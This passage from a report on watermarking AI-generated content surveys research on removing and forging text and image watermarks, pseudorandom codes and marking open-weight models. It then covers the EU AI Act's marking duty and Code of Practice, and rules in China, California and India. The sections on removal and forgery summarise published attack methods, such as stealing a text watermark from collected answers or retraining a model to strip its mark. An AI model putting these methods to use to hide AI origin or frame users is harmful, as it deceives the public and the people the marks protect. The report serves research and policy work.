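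The contest was easier than real life in two ways. The marks on the first track were variants of published academic methods, which the winners could study and practise on. Teams could also check their scores up to five times a day, while someone trying to remove a commercial mark gets such feedback only if they can use the company's detector.

*UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2024) describes a watermark-removal tool that needs neither feedback from a detector nor knowledge of the watermark. The tool worked more than half the time in tests on several AI models, including ones with Google's SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature, according to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*. *UnMarker* concludes that watermarking isn't a viable defence against deepfakes.

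Later papers describe limits to UnMarker. *DeMark* (2026), which promotes a rival method, reports that UnMarker takes up to five minutes per image and noticeably lowers quality. At that speed, one machine would need about five weeks to process 10,000 images. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) retested UnMarker on Tree-Ring, a watermark hidden in the random noise from which an image generator starts. The detector still found between 18% and 96% of the marks, depending on the version of UnMarker. When GPT-4o, a commercial model, redrew the images instead, the detector found 56%. That makes GPT-4o less effective than UnMarker's best version, but using it requires no expertise.

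*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tested 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of distortion and removal. No watermark survived all of them. Most modern ones withstood moderate compression, blurring and small crops, but many failed when the picture's geometry changed or when another AI model redrew it.

The results depended heavily on when the mark is added. Of the 32 methods, 26 add it to a finished image and 6 add it during generation. Redrawing especially damaged marks added to finished images, while the best of those added during generation held up much better. This is probably because a mark in the starting noise shapes the whole composition, which redrawing largely keeps, while a mark added later sits in fine detail that redrawing replaces. Google adds SynthID to finished images, which may make it more vulnerable to redrawing.

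Abud and colleagues also put a second watermark on images that already had one. Most first marks survived when the second came from a different company's method. Applying the same method twice usually erased the first mark, unless the two marks used different keys. This matters if several companies share one watermarking system, because an image can pass through two of their tools.

### Forging marks

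A forger puts a company's watermark on content that the company's model didn't make. A forged mark on a genuine photograph of police violence could persuade people that AI made the image, and one on a racist tirade could embarrass a chatbot company. If the mark identifies a user, the forgery could also incriminate that person.

Jovanović and colleagues showed that forging a text watermark could be cheap. They collected 30,000 answers from a watermarked model and used them to estimate which words its secret key made more likely. At the ChatGPT prices of January 2024, this would have cost $42. Their forgeries averaged about 450 tokens, and more than 80% were of good quality and passed as watermarked on a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The method worked equally well for harmful texts that the watermarked model would have refused to write.

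Adding the stolen information to the same paraphrasing program that had failed on long texts also raised the removal rate from almost nothing to more than 80%. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026), which developed watermark stealing further, reports several tests in which a detector set to a 1% false positive rate recognised no more than 3% of the paraphrased texts.

*AGMark* (2026) objects that stealing usually assumes practically unlimited access to the marked model. The $42 cost is no obstacle, but a company could notice an account that sends tens of thousands of unusual requests. The success rate also varies widely. When Li and colleagues tried Jovanović's method in a small test, the detector accepted at most 1% of the forgeries. It accepted 98% to 100% of those made with another method, and 47% to 64% were also of acceptable quality, but that method needed the model's word probabilities, which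 a company can keep private.

One defence is to make the favoured words depend on more of the preceding text. With 10,000 common tokens, there are a trillion possible sequences of three, far too many for a forger to observe. But, as with textGrain, a longer context makes the mark easier to remove. In Jovanović's tests, a version designed this way was harder to forge, though forgeries still succeeded 54% to 77% of the time, and ordinary paraphrasing removed its mark from 71% to 92% of long texts.

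All the schemes in that study change how often the model uses each word. SynthID-Text and textGrain preserve each word's average odds, and both use four preceding tokens, so the study's figures don't apply to them directly. Both still favour the same words whenever the same four tokens recur under the same key, so a forger could learn something from enough answers.

Among image watermarks, those placed in the generator's starting noise best survive redrawing, but they can be easy to copy. *CSGuard* (2026) describes how a forger can transfer such a mark from one user's picture to a completely different one, without the original model or knowledge of the watermark, so that the detector attributes the new picture to that user. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) argues that these forgeries are fundamentally limited because transferring more of the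 mark causes more distortion, and it uses this distortion to detect them.

A company that keeps logs can also defend against forgery by checking whether its model ever produced the disputed item. A missing record would be good evidence of forgery if the logs were complete. But the company would be judging a case in which it has an interest, and keeping logs threatens users' privacy.

### Pseudorandom codes

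A pseudorandom code produces strings of bits that look random to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can recognise them even after some bits have changed. Christ and Gunn introduced the idea in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). AI models already use random numbers to choose words or to create the noise from which they generate a picture, so a company can replace those numbers with a new code string each time.

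In a simplified version, the key is a list of 1,000 secret groups of three positions. The software chooses a string in which every group contains an even number of ones. In a truly random string only about half the groups would, with a standard deviation of about 16. If editing flips a share *e* of the bits, the chance that a group still has an even number is

(1 + (1 − 2*e*)³) / 2.

| Share of bits flipped | Groups still even, out of 1,000 | Standard deviations above chance |
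|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 32 |
| 10% | 756 | 16 |
| 25% | 563 | 4 |
| 40% | 504 | 0.3 |

Practical codes need larger groups to stop outsiders from finding them, but larger groups make the mark more fragile. With groups of seven, flipping 10% of the bits lowers the score to 6.6.

The main guarantee of a pseudorandom code is that, without the key, no efficient test can distinguish marked from unmarked output, even given many answers. This is stronger than the guarantee of Aaronson's scheme, in which each answer looks natural but answers to the same prompt repeat. A pseudorandom code uses a new string each time, so it causes no noticeable loss of variety or quality. It also prevents forgers from using the method of Jovanović and colleagues, who collected answers to learn which words the key makes more likely.

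Christ and Gunn also proved that a text watermark of this kind can survive cropping and a fixed rate of random substitutions and deletions, as long as the text has enough entropy. The proof doesn't cover a chatbot's rewrite of a paragraph, because those changes aren't random. Both guarantees also assume that certain problems involving noisy equations are too hard for computers to solve, which cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved.

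The impossibility theorem still applies to pseudorandom codes. As a remover keeps making changes, the share of flipped bits approaches half, and the groups come out even only by chance. The codes also don't stop someone from changing a few words of a marked text to make it harmful, or from copying a whole mark. A forger who reproduces a picture's starting noise also reproduces the code in it. *Reject and Report* (2026) proposes an image watermark that is undetectable without the key and shows when someone has forged it.

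### Open-weight models

SynthID-Text, textGrain and Aaronson's scheme all add watermarks through the software that picks words from the model's probabilities. The company runs that software for its own chatbot, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run the model with different software. This produces text without a watermark, with no need for a removal step and no loss of quality.

Developers can instead train the model so that its parameters produce the mark whatever software people use. Further training can weaken this mark, as it can any learned behavior. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) trained marked models on mathematics problems, then checked their answers to similar problems, and found that none of the watermarks it tested lasted. People who do such training may not be trying to hide anything, since adapting a model to a special task is a main reason to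 download one.

*OpenStamp* (2026) describes a newer watermark in a model's weights and tests it against about 60 million tokens of further training and against the compression commonly used to run models on cheaper hardware. It also discusses earlier evidence that, after a model learns to follow instructions, a mark can remain strong in general text but weaken in the model's answers to instructions. A developer who tested only general text would therefore overestimate how much of the model's everyday output carries the mark.

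Image models have the same problem. Stable Signature builds its mark into the part of the generator that produces the final picture, and in Abud's tests that mark withstood other watermarks placed on top of it. But Hu and colleagues showed in *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) that further training can remove the mark from the model while keeping picture quality high. Every picture the altered model produces is then unmarked, so someone can do the training once and share the model.

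### Careless users and determined deceivers

These experiments support a watermarking rule aimed at catching careless users. Nearly all the removals required someone to rewrite, redraw or retrain something, and many people who paste an answer or post a picture do none of that. Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks are useful for keeping AI output out of training data and for making cheating harder. The rule should require high detection of unedited content and of ordinary edits, at a published false positive rate. It shouldn't require marks that nobody can remove, because no company could comply.

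However, the group of careless users may be shrinking. Asking a second chatbot to shorten a text takes seconds, and a person who does so for innocent reasons may remove the mark as thoroughly as a cheat would. Companies could reduce this problem if every major chatbot marked its own rewrites, but the first company's detector would still find nothing, so a teacher would need a combined checking service like the one Knott and colleagues proposed.

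A watermark offers much less protection against determined deceivers than against careless users, and a high overall detection rate can hide this. Suppose careless users post 900 of every 1,000 AI images on a platform and deceivers post the other 100. If the detector catches 95% of the first group and 10% of the second, it catches 865 images, or about 87%. But it misses 90 of the deceivers' 100 images. A regulator who saw only the overall rate would think the policy was working well.

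A policy aimed at deceivers therefore has to work when the watermark is missing or false. Zhang and colleagues point out that, with disinformation, who published something often matters more than whether AI made it. News organisations can sign their genuine photographs, banks can confirm a payment request through a second channel, and platforms can act against coordinated accounts without knowing how they produced their posts. A court or university that finds a watermark should look for other evidence before punishing anyone, since a forger may have put it there.

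## The European Union's duty to mark AI content

The European Union requires every company that supplies generative AI there to mark its output, which has reduced the commercial risk a company takes by marking AI content when its competitors don't. The duty is in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and took effect on 2 August 2026.

### Duties of providers and deployers

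Article 50 distinguishes providers, which supply AI systems, from deployers, which use them. Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that AI generated or altered them. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. "Interoperable" means that different companies' marks and detectors work together.

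The duty doesn't cover AI that only helps with standard editing, or that leaves the user's material and its meaning substantially unchanged. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, reports that draft guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, exempt spellchecking, grammar correction and format conversion. The rule is harder to apply to photographs. *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, mentions software that enlarges a picture by filling in detail it has learned from other pictures. It isn't clear at what point the result becomes synthetic. The rule's wording also doesn't settle whether AI translations must be marked, since a good translation replaces every word and keeps the meaning.

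Deployers must disclose a deepfake no later than when someone first sees or hears it. A deepfake is an AI-made or altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would wrongly seem authentic. This includes a fabricated speech by a politician but not a video of a talking cat. An obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work needs only a notice that doesn't spoil the work, such as one in the closing credits.

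Deployers must also disclose AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a publisher that follows the EU's code of practice has to identify who is responsible and document its review procedure, but needn't record each review. The exemption is broad enough that a newspaper could have a chatbot draft its council reports, check each one and print them without a label. The chatbot's provider would still have to watermark the text, so a fact-checker with access to the detector might discover that the reports were AI-generated.

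### Dates and fines

An amendment reprinted in Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gave providers until 2 December 2026 to make systems already on the market before 2 August comply with the marking rule. Newer systems had to comply from launch, and deployers got no extra time.

Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Meta's revenue was $56.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the marketing trade publication PPC Land (2026). Four such quarters would put its maximum fine at about $6.8 billion.

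The European Commission published its guidelines interpreting the duty on 20 July, thirteen days before the duty began, so companies had little time to study them. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once translations into all the EU's languages were ready.

### Two marks on files, one on plain text

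The article doesn't specify any technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June, provides the detail. Signing is voluntary. According to the Commission, companies that sign can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while the rest have to satisfy individual market surveillance authorities that their own methods are adequate. But signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance. DLA Piper also warns that someone suing a company could cite the code as evidence of what the company should have done.

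Signatories must put at least two marks on images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs: digitally signed metadata, and an invisible watermark in case the metadata gets lost. They may use another method if they can prove it works at least as well. One mark is enough for a device that keeps everything it generates inside a closed environment.

Logs of past output are optional, and a signatory can't rely on them alone, even though log search has shown strong results against paraphrasing. A signatory that keeps logs has to limit them to the AI's output, give users control over what is stored and for how long, and respect the protection of journalists' sources.

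Plain text in a chat window can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. The code requires one for text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and exempts "very short text", which Freshfields takes to mean anything below that length. The exemption makes technical sense, because even at 200 tokens OpenAI's detector missed about one in five marked passages in the company's own test. But many product reviews, social media posts and scam messages are shorter than 150 words. Some will probably carry a watermark anyway, because a chatbot generates its first words before the length of the answer is determined, but they will seldom be long enough for a detector to identify the watermark reliably.

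PPC Land reports that earlier drafts let companies issue a provenance certificate for text instead of watermarking it. That option is gone, so a signatory whose chatbot writes plain text must watermark it or prove that another method works equally well.

### Standards without a pass mark

The code calls for low error rates but sets no maximum. Signatories must test their marks and detectors before releasing a system and regularly afterwards. They can use their own tests until the EU's AI Office endorses common ones.

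This comes close to the 2023 proposal to make release depend on a working detector. Dino Pedreschi, who co-wrote the proposal, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the code's rules for providers, so the proposal may have had more influence than the AI Act suggests. The code also shares the proposal's main weakness, which is that it sets no pass mark.

The robustness requirements look demanding. Marks should survive compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. For text, the code counts paraphrasing and translation into another language and back as typical processing, not as attacks. In tests by Li and colleagues, one rewrite removed about 80% to 90% of the detected marks, so a strict regulator could fail most text watermarks. The words "to the extent technically feasible" protect companies, but without a common test, a regulator will struggle to tell whether a watermark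 is weak because the technology is limited or because the company made little effort.

The Commission had evidence of these limits before the code was final. Puccetti's study of text marking, completed in January 2026, assessed five families of methods against five criteria. Four of the criteria come from the marking rule, and the fifth, accessibility, comes from Article 50(5), which requires clear and accessible information.

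| Criterion | What it covers | Puccetti's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Telling AI text from human text | Promising, with room for improvement |
| Robustness | Maturity and survival of editing | Promising, but robust marks are open to forgery |
| Reliability | Consistency across uses and resistance to forgery | Promising, but marks that resist forgery are easy to remove |
| Accessibility | Whether people can run a check and understand the result | Every method can meet it |
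| Interoperability | Whether one check can cover every provider and method | No method can meet it without agreement among providers and with regulators |

No single method met all five. Puccetti recommends combining watermarks with signed metadata for general-purpose chatbots, but notes that a forger can strip the metadata and then alter the watermarked text. The two marks the code requires can fail in the same way.

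### Detectors and who can use them

Signatories have to provide a free detector for every kind of mark they use, as a public specification, a program to download or an online service. The general public must have access to the detector if they may come across the content. IPTC expects this to let outsiders build tools that check images automatically even after the metadata is gone.

Companies may restrict access to detectors for plain-text watermarks, because a weak result could mislead people. They must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. The restriction is supposed to end when better detectors become the state of the art. OpenAI and Anthropic use this exception. OpenAI has said it will decide on applications case by case, but the code seems to leave it less freedom.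 OpenAI can check who is applying and impose safeguards, but it has committed to giving these groups access.

An accused student isn't on the list. Still, a university that runs a check can download a signed result with the time and a hash of the submitted text, and the result must include the kind of mark the detector found. The university could give the student a copy, which would at least show that it had tested the right essay.

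Other rules deal with practical problems:

- **Volume.** Regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups must get unlimited free checks. Google's public detector has daily limits, so Google needs to offer them another route. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge other people who make very heavy use of an expensive detector.
- **Privacy.** The provider must delete submitted content immediately after the check, though it may briefly keep minimal data for security.
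- **Closure.** A replacement detector has to recognise older marks. If a company withdraws its detector without replacing it, it must hand it over to the authorities. This would help with services like Sora, whose videos are still circulating after it closed.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a standard way for software to query each signatory's detector, put a publicly readable marker in the content to show which detector to use, run a shared detector, or use a comparable method. Google's SynthID Detector, which covers images, video and audio from four companies, already resembles a shared detector.

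Checking text against every company's detector raises the risk of false accusations. Suppose a service sends each essay to 20 detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a human-written essay is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To reduce that, the service would need much stricter thresholds, which would miss more AI text. A signpost showing which detector to run avoids most of this problem, but it is hard to put in plain text, and one that anyone can read is also easier to find and remove.

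### Keeping the marks attached

A signatory's AI system must keep any metadata marks it recognises in files that users upload, as far as is technically feasible. Signatories must also forbid users from deliberately removing these marks. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft went further and recommended that companies' terms prohibit altering or removing watermarks, while the final clause mentions only metadata. The code therefore does not require terms that forbid asking another chatbot to paraphrase a watermarked essay.

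Signatories may not sell or promote tools made to remove either kind of mark. This ban doesn't apply to anyone who hasn't signed, including the independent programmers who release such tools.

A larger gap is that the code only encourages platforms and search engines to preserve metadata. A provider could follow every marking rule and still have the metadata removed or hidden when someone posts the file, as happened in The Washington Post's test. Garina reports that under the draft guidelines, platforms that only host other people's content generally aren't deployers, so Article 50 doesn't require them to label it either. Very large platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

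### Open-weight models and the changes between drafts

Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems, and someone who only publishes a model's weights may not be one. Cooley's account of the first draft of the code, from December 2025, says the draft proposed that open-weight models carry marks in their weights, to make compliance easier for companies that build on them. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the second draft only "encouraged" model providers to add marks. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group, listed open-weight models among four areas where that draft needed strengthening. The final code kept the second draft's weaker wording.

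A firm that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model must therefore mark its output, even if the model's developer gave it no help. The case for a stricter rule for developers is that one developer could do the marking for thousands of such firms. But further training can remove the available marks, so a stricter rule might have made little more content detectable while discouraging developers from publishing models. Puccetti recommends marking the weights but opposes restricting open models for the sake of detection.

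Freshfields describes several other changes, most of which gave companies more freedom.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Number of marks | Several, without details | At least two on files, one on plain text |
| Logs and fingerprints (compact descriptions used to find copies) | Required "where necessary" | Optional |
| Publicly readable watermark on images, audio and video | Required in the second draft | One of four ways to make detectors work together |
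| Visible labels | Had to separate fully AI-generated from AI-assisted content | A basic "AI" icon is enough |

The rule on making detectors work together became stricter because it now has a deadline. The simpler labels are worse for people who use AI lightly and openly, because the basic icon doesn't correct readers who assume that AI did everything. People in the EU's user tests found icons marked "generated" or "modified" clearer, but deployers don't have to use them.

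### Who signed

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, and 266 were on the European Commission's list by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, including 56 that had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania.

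Amazon, Apple, Adobe, xAI, Midjourney, ElevenLabs and DeepSeek were not on the November list. Some mark content anyway. Adobe helps lead the Content Credentials project, and Apple and ElevenLabs are partners in Google's SynthID. The other four are more of a concern, particularly xAI and DeepSeek, because the Future of Life Institute found no marks on their content in 2025. The law applies to all of them if people in the EU use their systems, but the authorities will have to assess each company's methods separately.

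Google and Meta both criticised the rules as they signed. Google's Massin warned that adding regulation while the technology was still developing could conflict with the EU's aims to simplify its laws and make its companies more competitive. She also thought that many overlapping labels and legal notices would confuse people. Meta's head of European public policy, Markus Reinisch, likewise said that too many labels could overwhelm people, PPC Land reports. Meta had refused to sign a separate EU code on general-purpose AI models a year earlier.

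The worry about labels is reasonable, but it applies mainly to deployers' duties. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The provider section that Google and Meta signed, however, requires invisible marks and makes a tool for adding visible labels optional. Invisible marks could even reduce the clutter if platforms used them to show one consistent label.

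### What has changed so far

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only one of seven leading developers, Google, marked text in its products. By early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral had also adopted text watermarks. The EU's rule is the most likely reason. OpenAI had kept a prototype unreleased for years, then presented its new watermark as a response to the rule. Anthropic announced its plans shortly after the duty began, and Mistral published its method on 2 December, the day the extension for older systems ended.

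The three companies signed the same code but apply their marks differently. Anthropic marks text worldwide, OpenAI by default only in the EU, and Mistral by default only in its own app. OpenAI and Mistral let business customers choose whether to mark text. The code's drafters made this easier when they stopped requiring marks from model providers. Cooley warned in April that firms building on such models couldn't assume the models would come with a watermark.

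OpenAI's regional approach may yet cause a dispute. The draft guidelines cover companies outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. If an agency in New York has ChatGPT write an advertisement for French readers, the text will probably be unmarked even though its whole audience is in the EU. Anthropic's worldwide watermark avoids that problem, but it also marks text for many people the law doesn't cover.

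### Enforcement

The Commission's September and November updates on the code mention no fines or investigations. This is weak evidence that there have been none, because national authorities may open their own cases. But those authorities had little time to act against the best-known chatbots, since systems launched before August had until December to comply.

The easiest first case to prove would be against a company that adds no mark or provides no detector. It would be much harder to punish a company for a mark that disappears too easily, because the authority would have to show that a better one was feasible at a reasonable cost. Garina expects much to depend on how the authorities interpret the rules, and different countries may well interpret them differently.

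Spreading deepfakes can also be an offence under national law. According to DLA Piper, it is an offence in France to distribute AI-generated images or words of an identifiable person without their consent, unless the AI origin is obvious or disclosed. Prosecutors can use that law even when the deepfake came from an open-weight model that didn't mark it.

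## Rules in China, California and India

The EU only encourages platforms to keep the marks on files that people post. China, California and India make platforms responsible for checking or showing marks, and all three restrict removing them.

| Question | China | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark? | Providers of AI generation services | Anyone whose generative AI system is open to the public in the state | Online services that let people create or alter synthetic content |
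| Which media? | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Images, audio and video | Realistic images, audio and video of people or events |
| Visible mark? | Yes, where content could mislead the public | No | Yes |
| Hidden mark? | Metadata required, watermark encouraged | Yes, where feasible | Metadata or a similar method, where feasible |
| What must platforms do? | Check uploads and label them | From 2027, find, show and preserve provenance data | Ask users to declare AI content, check their answers and label it |
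| Who may not remove marks? | Anyone acting maliciously, or supplying tools for it | Large platforms | The service that made the content may not enable removal |
| Penalty | Set by other laws | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | Possible loss of immunity for users' content |

### China's labels

China adopted its labelling rules in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September. *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA, 2025, in translation) requires a notice in or beside text, a spoken or rhythmic signal in audio, and a conspicuous notice on an image or at the start of a video. Downloaded files must also carry the label.

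A mandatory national standard, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, requires the lettering on an image to be at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side. The audio signal can be the rhythm short-long, short-short, Morse code for "AI". Listeners can recognise it without software, an advantage robotic voices also have, according to Schneier on Security. But anyone can cut a short rhythm out of a recording, whereas a robotic voice marks every second of speech.

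Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, giving their name or code and a reference number for the content. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them, so a cropped screenshot can remove both required labels from a picture.

Platforms have to check the metadata of what people post and add their own notice, which depends on the evidence:

- If the metadata contains a label, the notice identifies the content as AI-generated.
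- If it doesn't, but the user declares that AI made the content, the notice warns that this may be so.
- If the platform finds only a visible label or other signs of AI, the notice describes the content as suspected AI.

The last rule covers content from models that add no metadata, but it requires platforms to judge from much weaker evidence, so they will sometimes label human work by mistake. Calling the content "suspected" at least shows viewers that the judgement is uncertain.

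A film-maker or advertiser can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label. The provider's user agreement must first make clear that the user becomes responsible for labelling, and the provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. If the copy turns up in a scam during that time, investigators may be able to find out who requested it.

The measures set no fines of their own and leave penalties to existing laws. Regulators can still apply pressure through app stores, which must check a generative AI service's labelling materials before listing it. Providers must also submit such materials when they register their algorithms or go through a safety assessment. These requirements are similar to the rule Knott and colleagues proposed in 2023, except that providers have to document their labels instead of demonstrating a working detector.

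The rules seem to have changed companies' behaviour quickly. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no marks on output from DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. By early September both had introduced measures to comply, as had the video platform Douyin and the social network Xiaohongshu, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). Zhipu's chatbot displayed an "AI-generated" notice and added a disclaimer to text that users copied. Users can easily delete that disclaimer, and the companies' announcements don't show how often labels reach viewers. Caixin Global also reports a three-month national campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2025, but it was due to end before the labelling rules took effect, so it is weak evidence of how strictly regulators enforce them.

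### California's hidden marks and free checker

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024 and has already amended it twice. AB 853 (2025) postponed the start and added duties for platforms and device makers. SB 1000 (2026) rewrote the duties of AI providers less than two months after they took effect. The current dates are:

- **2 August 2026:** Providers' duties began, on the same day as the EU's marking rule.
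- **30 September 2026:** SB 1000 took effect as soon as it became law.
- **1 January 2027:** Duties begin for large platforms and for sites where people download AI models.
- **1 January 2028:** Duties begin for makers of cameras, phones and recorders.

The Act doesn't require any mark on text. For images, audio and video, the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026) requires a hidden mark that names the provider and the system, gives the date and time, and includes a unique identifier. The mark must also show whether the system created the content or altered it. That would help distinguish an entirely AI-generated image of a flood from a real photograph in which someone used AI to remove a lamp post. The mark can link to a permanent web page that holds these details, so a watermark needs room only for a short code.

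The original Act, as reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, also required providers to offer users a visible mark. SB 1000 dropped this requirement, for the stated reason that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust, though lawmakers could instead have required the two to agree. Viewers probably lost little, because users could always decline the visible mark, and anyone planning to deceive people would have declined it.

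Providers must offer the public a free tool that checks content for their marks. SB 1000 renamed it from "AI detection tool" to "disclosure verification tool", a more accurate name for what it can do. Users must be able to upload a file or give a link, and other software must be able to query the tool. The Act sets no maximum error rate for the tool and no numerical threshold for how hard the marks must be to remove.

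The Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users until SB 1000 removed that threshold, so it now applies even to a start-up with a thousand users. The cost should be manageable, because providers may direct people to a suitable tool run by somebody else, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. Google's SynthID Detector is one candidate, but it requires an account, which may conflict with the Act's ban on demanding more personal information than is strictly necessary. The Act does allow reasonable limits on access to prevent misuse, so Google could argue that it needs accounts to enforce its daily limits.

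California's rules also influenced Europe's. The leaders of the group that drafted the EU code's marking rules say the Act played an "instrumental role" in their work (Office of Senator Josh Becker, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, 2026).

### Licences that protect the marks

A firm that licenses another company's model might switch off the marking. Under the original Act, providers' licences had to require licensees to preserve the hidden mark. Providers had to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled the mark, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

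SB 1000 gives licensees a chance to fix the problem:

1. The provider tells each licensee about its duties when it grants the licence.
2. If the provider discovers that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it breaks the Act, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning.
3. A licensee that gets a warning has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using the system, and to report which it did.
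4. If the licensee doesn't report back, or admits that it did neither, the provider must inform California's attorney general.

The new process avoids shutting down an honest firm over a software error. But providers don't have to monitor their licensees, and the duty applies only if they know about a breach, so they have a reason not to look. The process also does little about open-weight models, because a developer usually can't identify the people who download its files.

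AB 853 is meant to close that gap by regulating the sites that distribute models. According to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), from 2027 these sites may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that doesn't add the required hidden marks. A developer could comply by supplying marking software with the model, but users could then run the model without it. If the rule required marks that nobody could switch off, sites might have to remove almost every open-weight image model.

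### Platforms and cameras

The platform rules apply to social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services with more than 2 million monthly users. These services must check files for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when the data reliably indicates that a file came from AI or a camera, and let users inspect the data. They may not knowingly strip this data where keeping it is technically feasible.

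An early draft of the California bill was stricter. It included a duty to retain any available provenance data, according to the California Assembly's analysis, and it also covered advertising networks. Amendments in September 2025 removed several duties on platforms and device makers (California Legislature, 2025).

The limit to standard formats matters most. Platforms will have to preserve and show data such as Content Credentials, but a company's own invisible watermark, such as SynthID, may not count because only that company's detector can read it. A platform could therefore follow the rule and still give no notice on an AI picture that had lost its metadata before upload, even if the picture contained a readable watermark. China's rule on suspected content would at least require a notice if the platform detected the watermark.

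It is also unclear how far the ban on stripping provenance data protects files that people download from a platform and post elsewhere. Another bill, AB 2713, proposed to forbid platforms from stripping this data from downloads, according to the California Legislature.

Device makers must ensure that new cameras, phones and recorders embed provenance data by default in what they capture, where this is feasible under a widely adopted standard. This data helps prove that real photographs are real. According to a legislative analysis quoted by LexBlog, enforcement should be "more feasible" for device makers because there are few of them.

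The penalty for platforms and providers is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If courts count only days, a company that broke one rule for a year would owe about $1.8 million. Meta's revenue in early 2026 was about $7,000 a second, which is more than the penalty for a whole day. If courts count every stripped file as a violation, the penalty for a million files would be $5 billion. The Act is unclear about which method applies, and the answer will largely determine whether big platforms take the rule seriously.

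### Federal policy in the United States

No U.S. federal law requires AI companies to mark their output. In 2023, companies promised the Biden administration that they would develop watermarks or similar methods for AI-generated images and audio. An executive order that October told the Commerce Department to prepare guidance on marking and detection. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The companies' promises and the technical guidance written under the order remain, but neither is legally binding.

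Since then, the federal government has mostly tried to limit what states can do. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered "onerous". In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national standard. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that treats some state AI laws as invalid where they conflict with federal rules. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out in late November. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law.

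ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states have continued to pass AI laws. California finalized SB 1000 the same week AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

Congress could still override California's rules. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. The current bill from the same two sponsors, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, none of which obviously includes marking content. One sponsor now wants stricter state laws to survive.

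A lawsuit may be a nearer threat. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. California's platform duties could draw a similar lawsuit once they begin in January.

### India's amended IT rules

India's Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026, took effect on 20 February. They cover AI-made or altered sound and images that people could mistake for a real person or event. They do not cover text, and they exempt routine editing such as colour correction or noise reduction.

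A service that lets people make such content must add a prominent visible label, or a spoken notice at the start of audio. It must also embed permanent metadata or another record of origin, including a unique identifier, as far as is technically feasible. An October 2025 draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of a picture or play during the first 10% of a recording. The final rules dropped these figures, which gives designers more freedom but leaves room for disputes over what counts as prominent.

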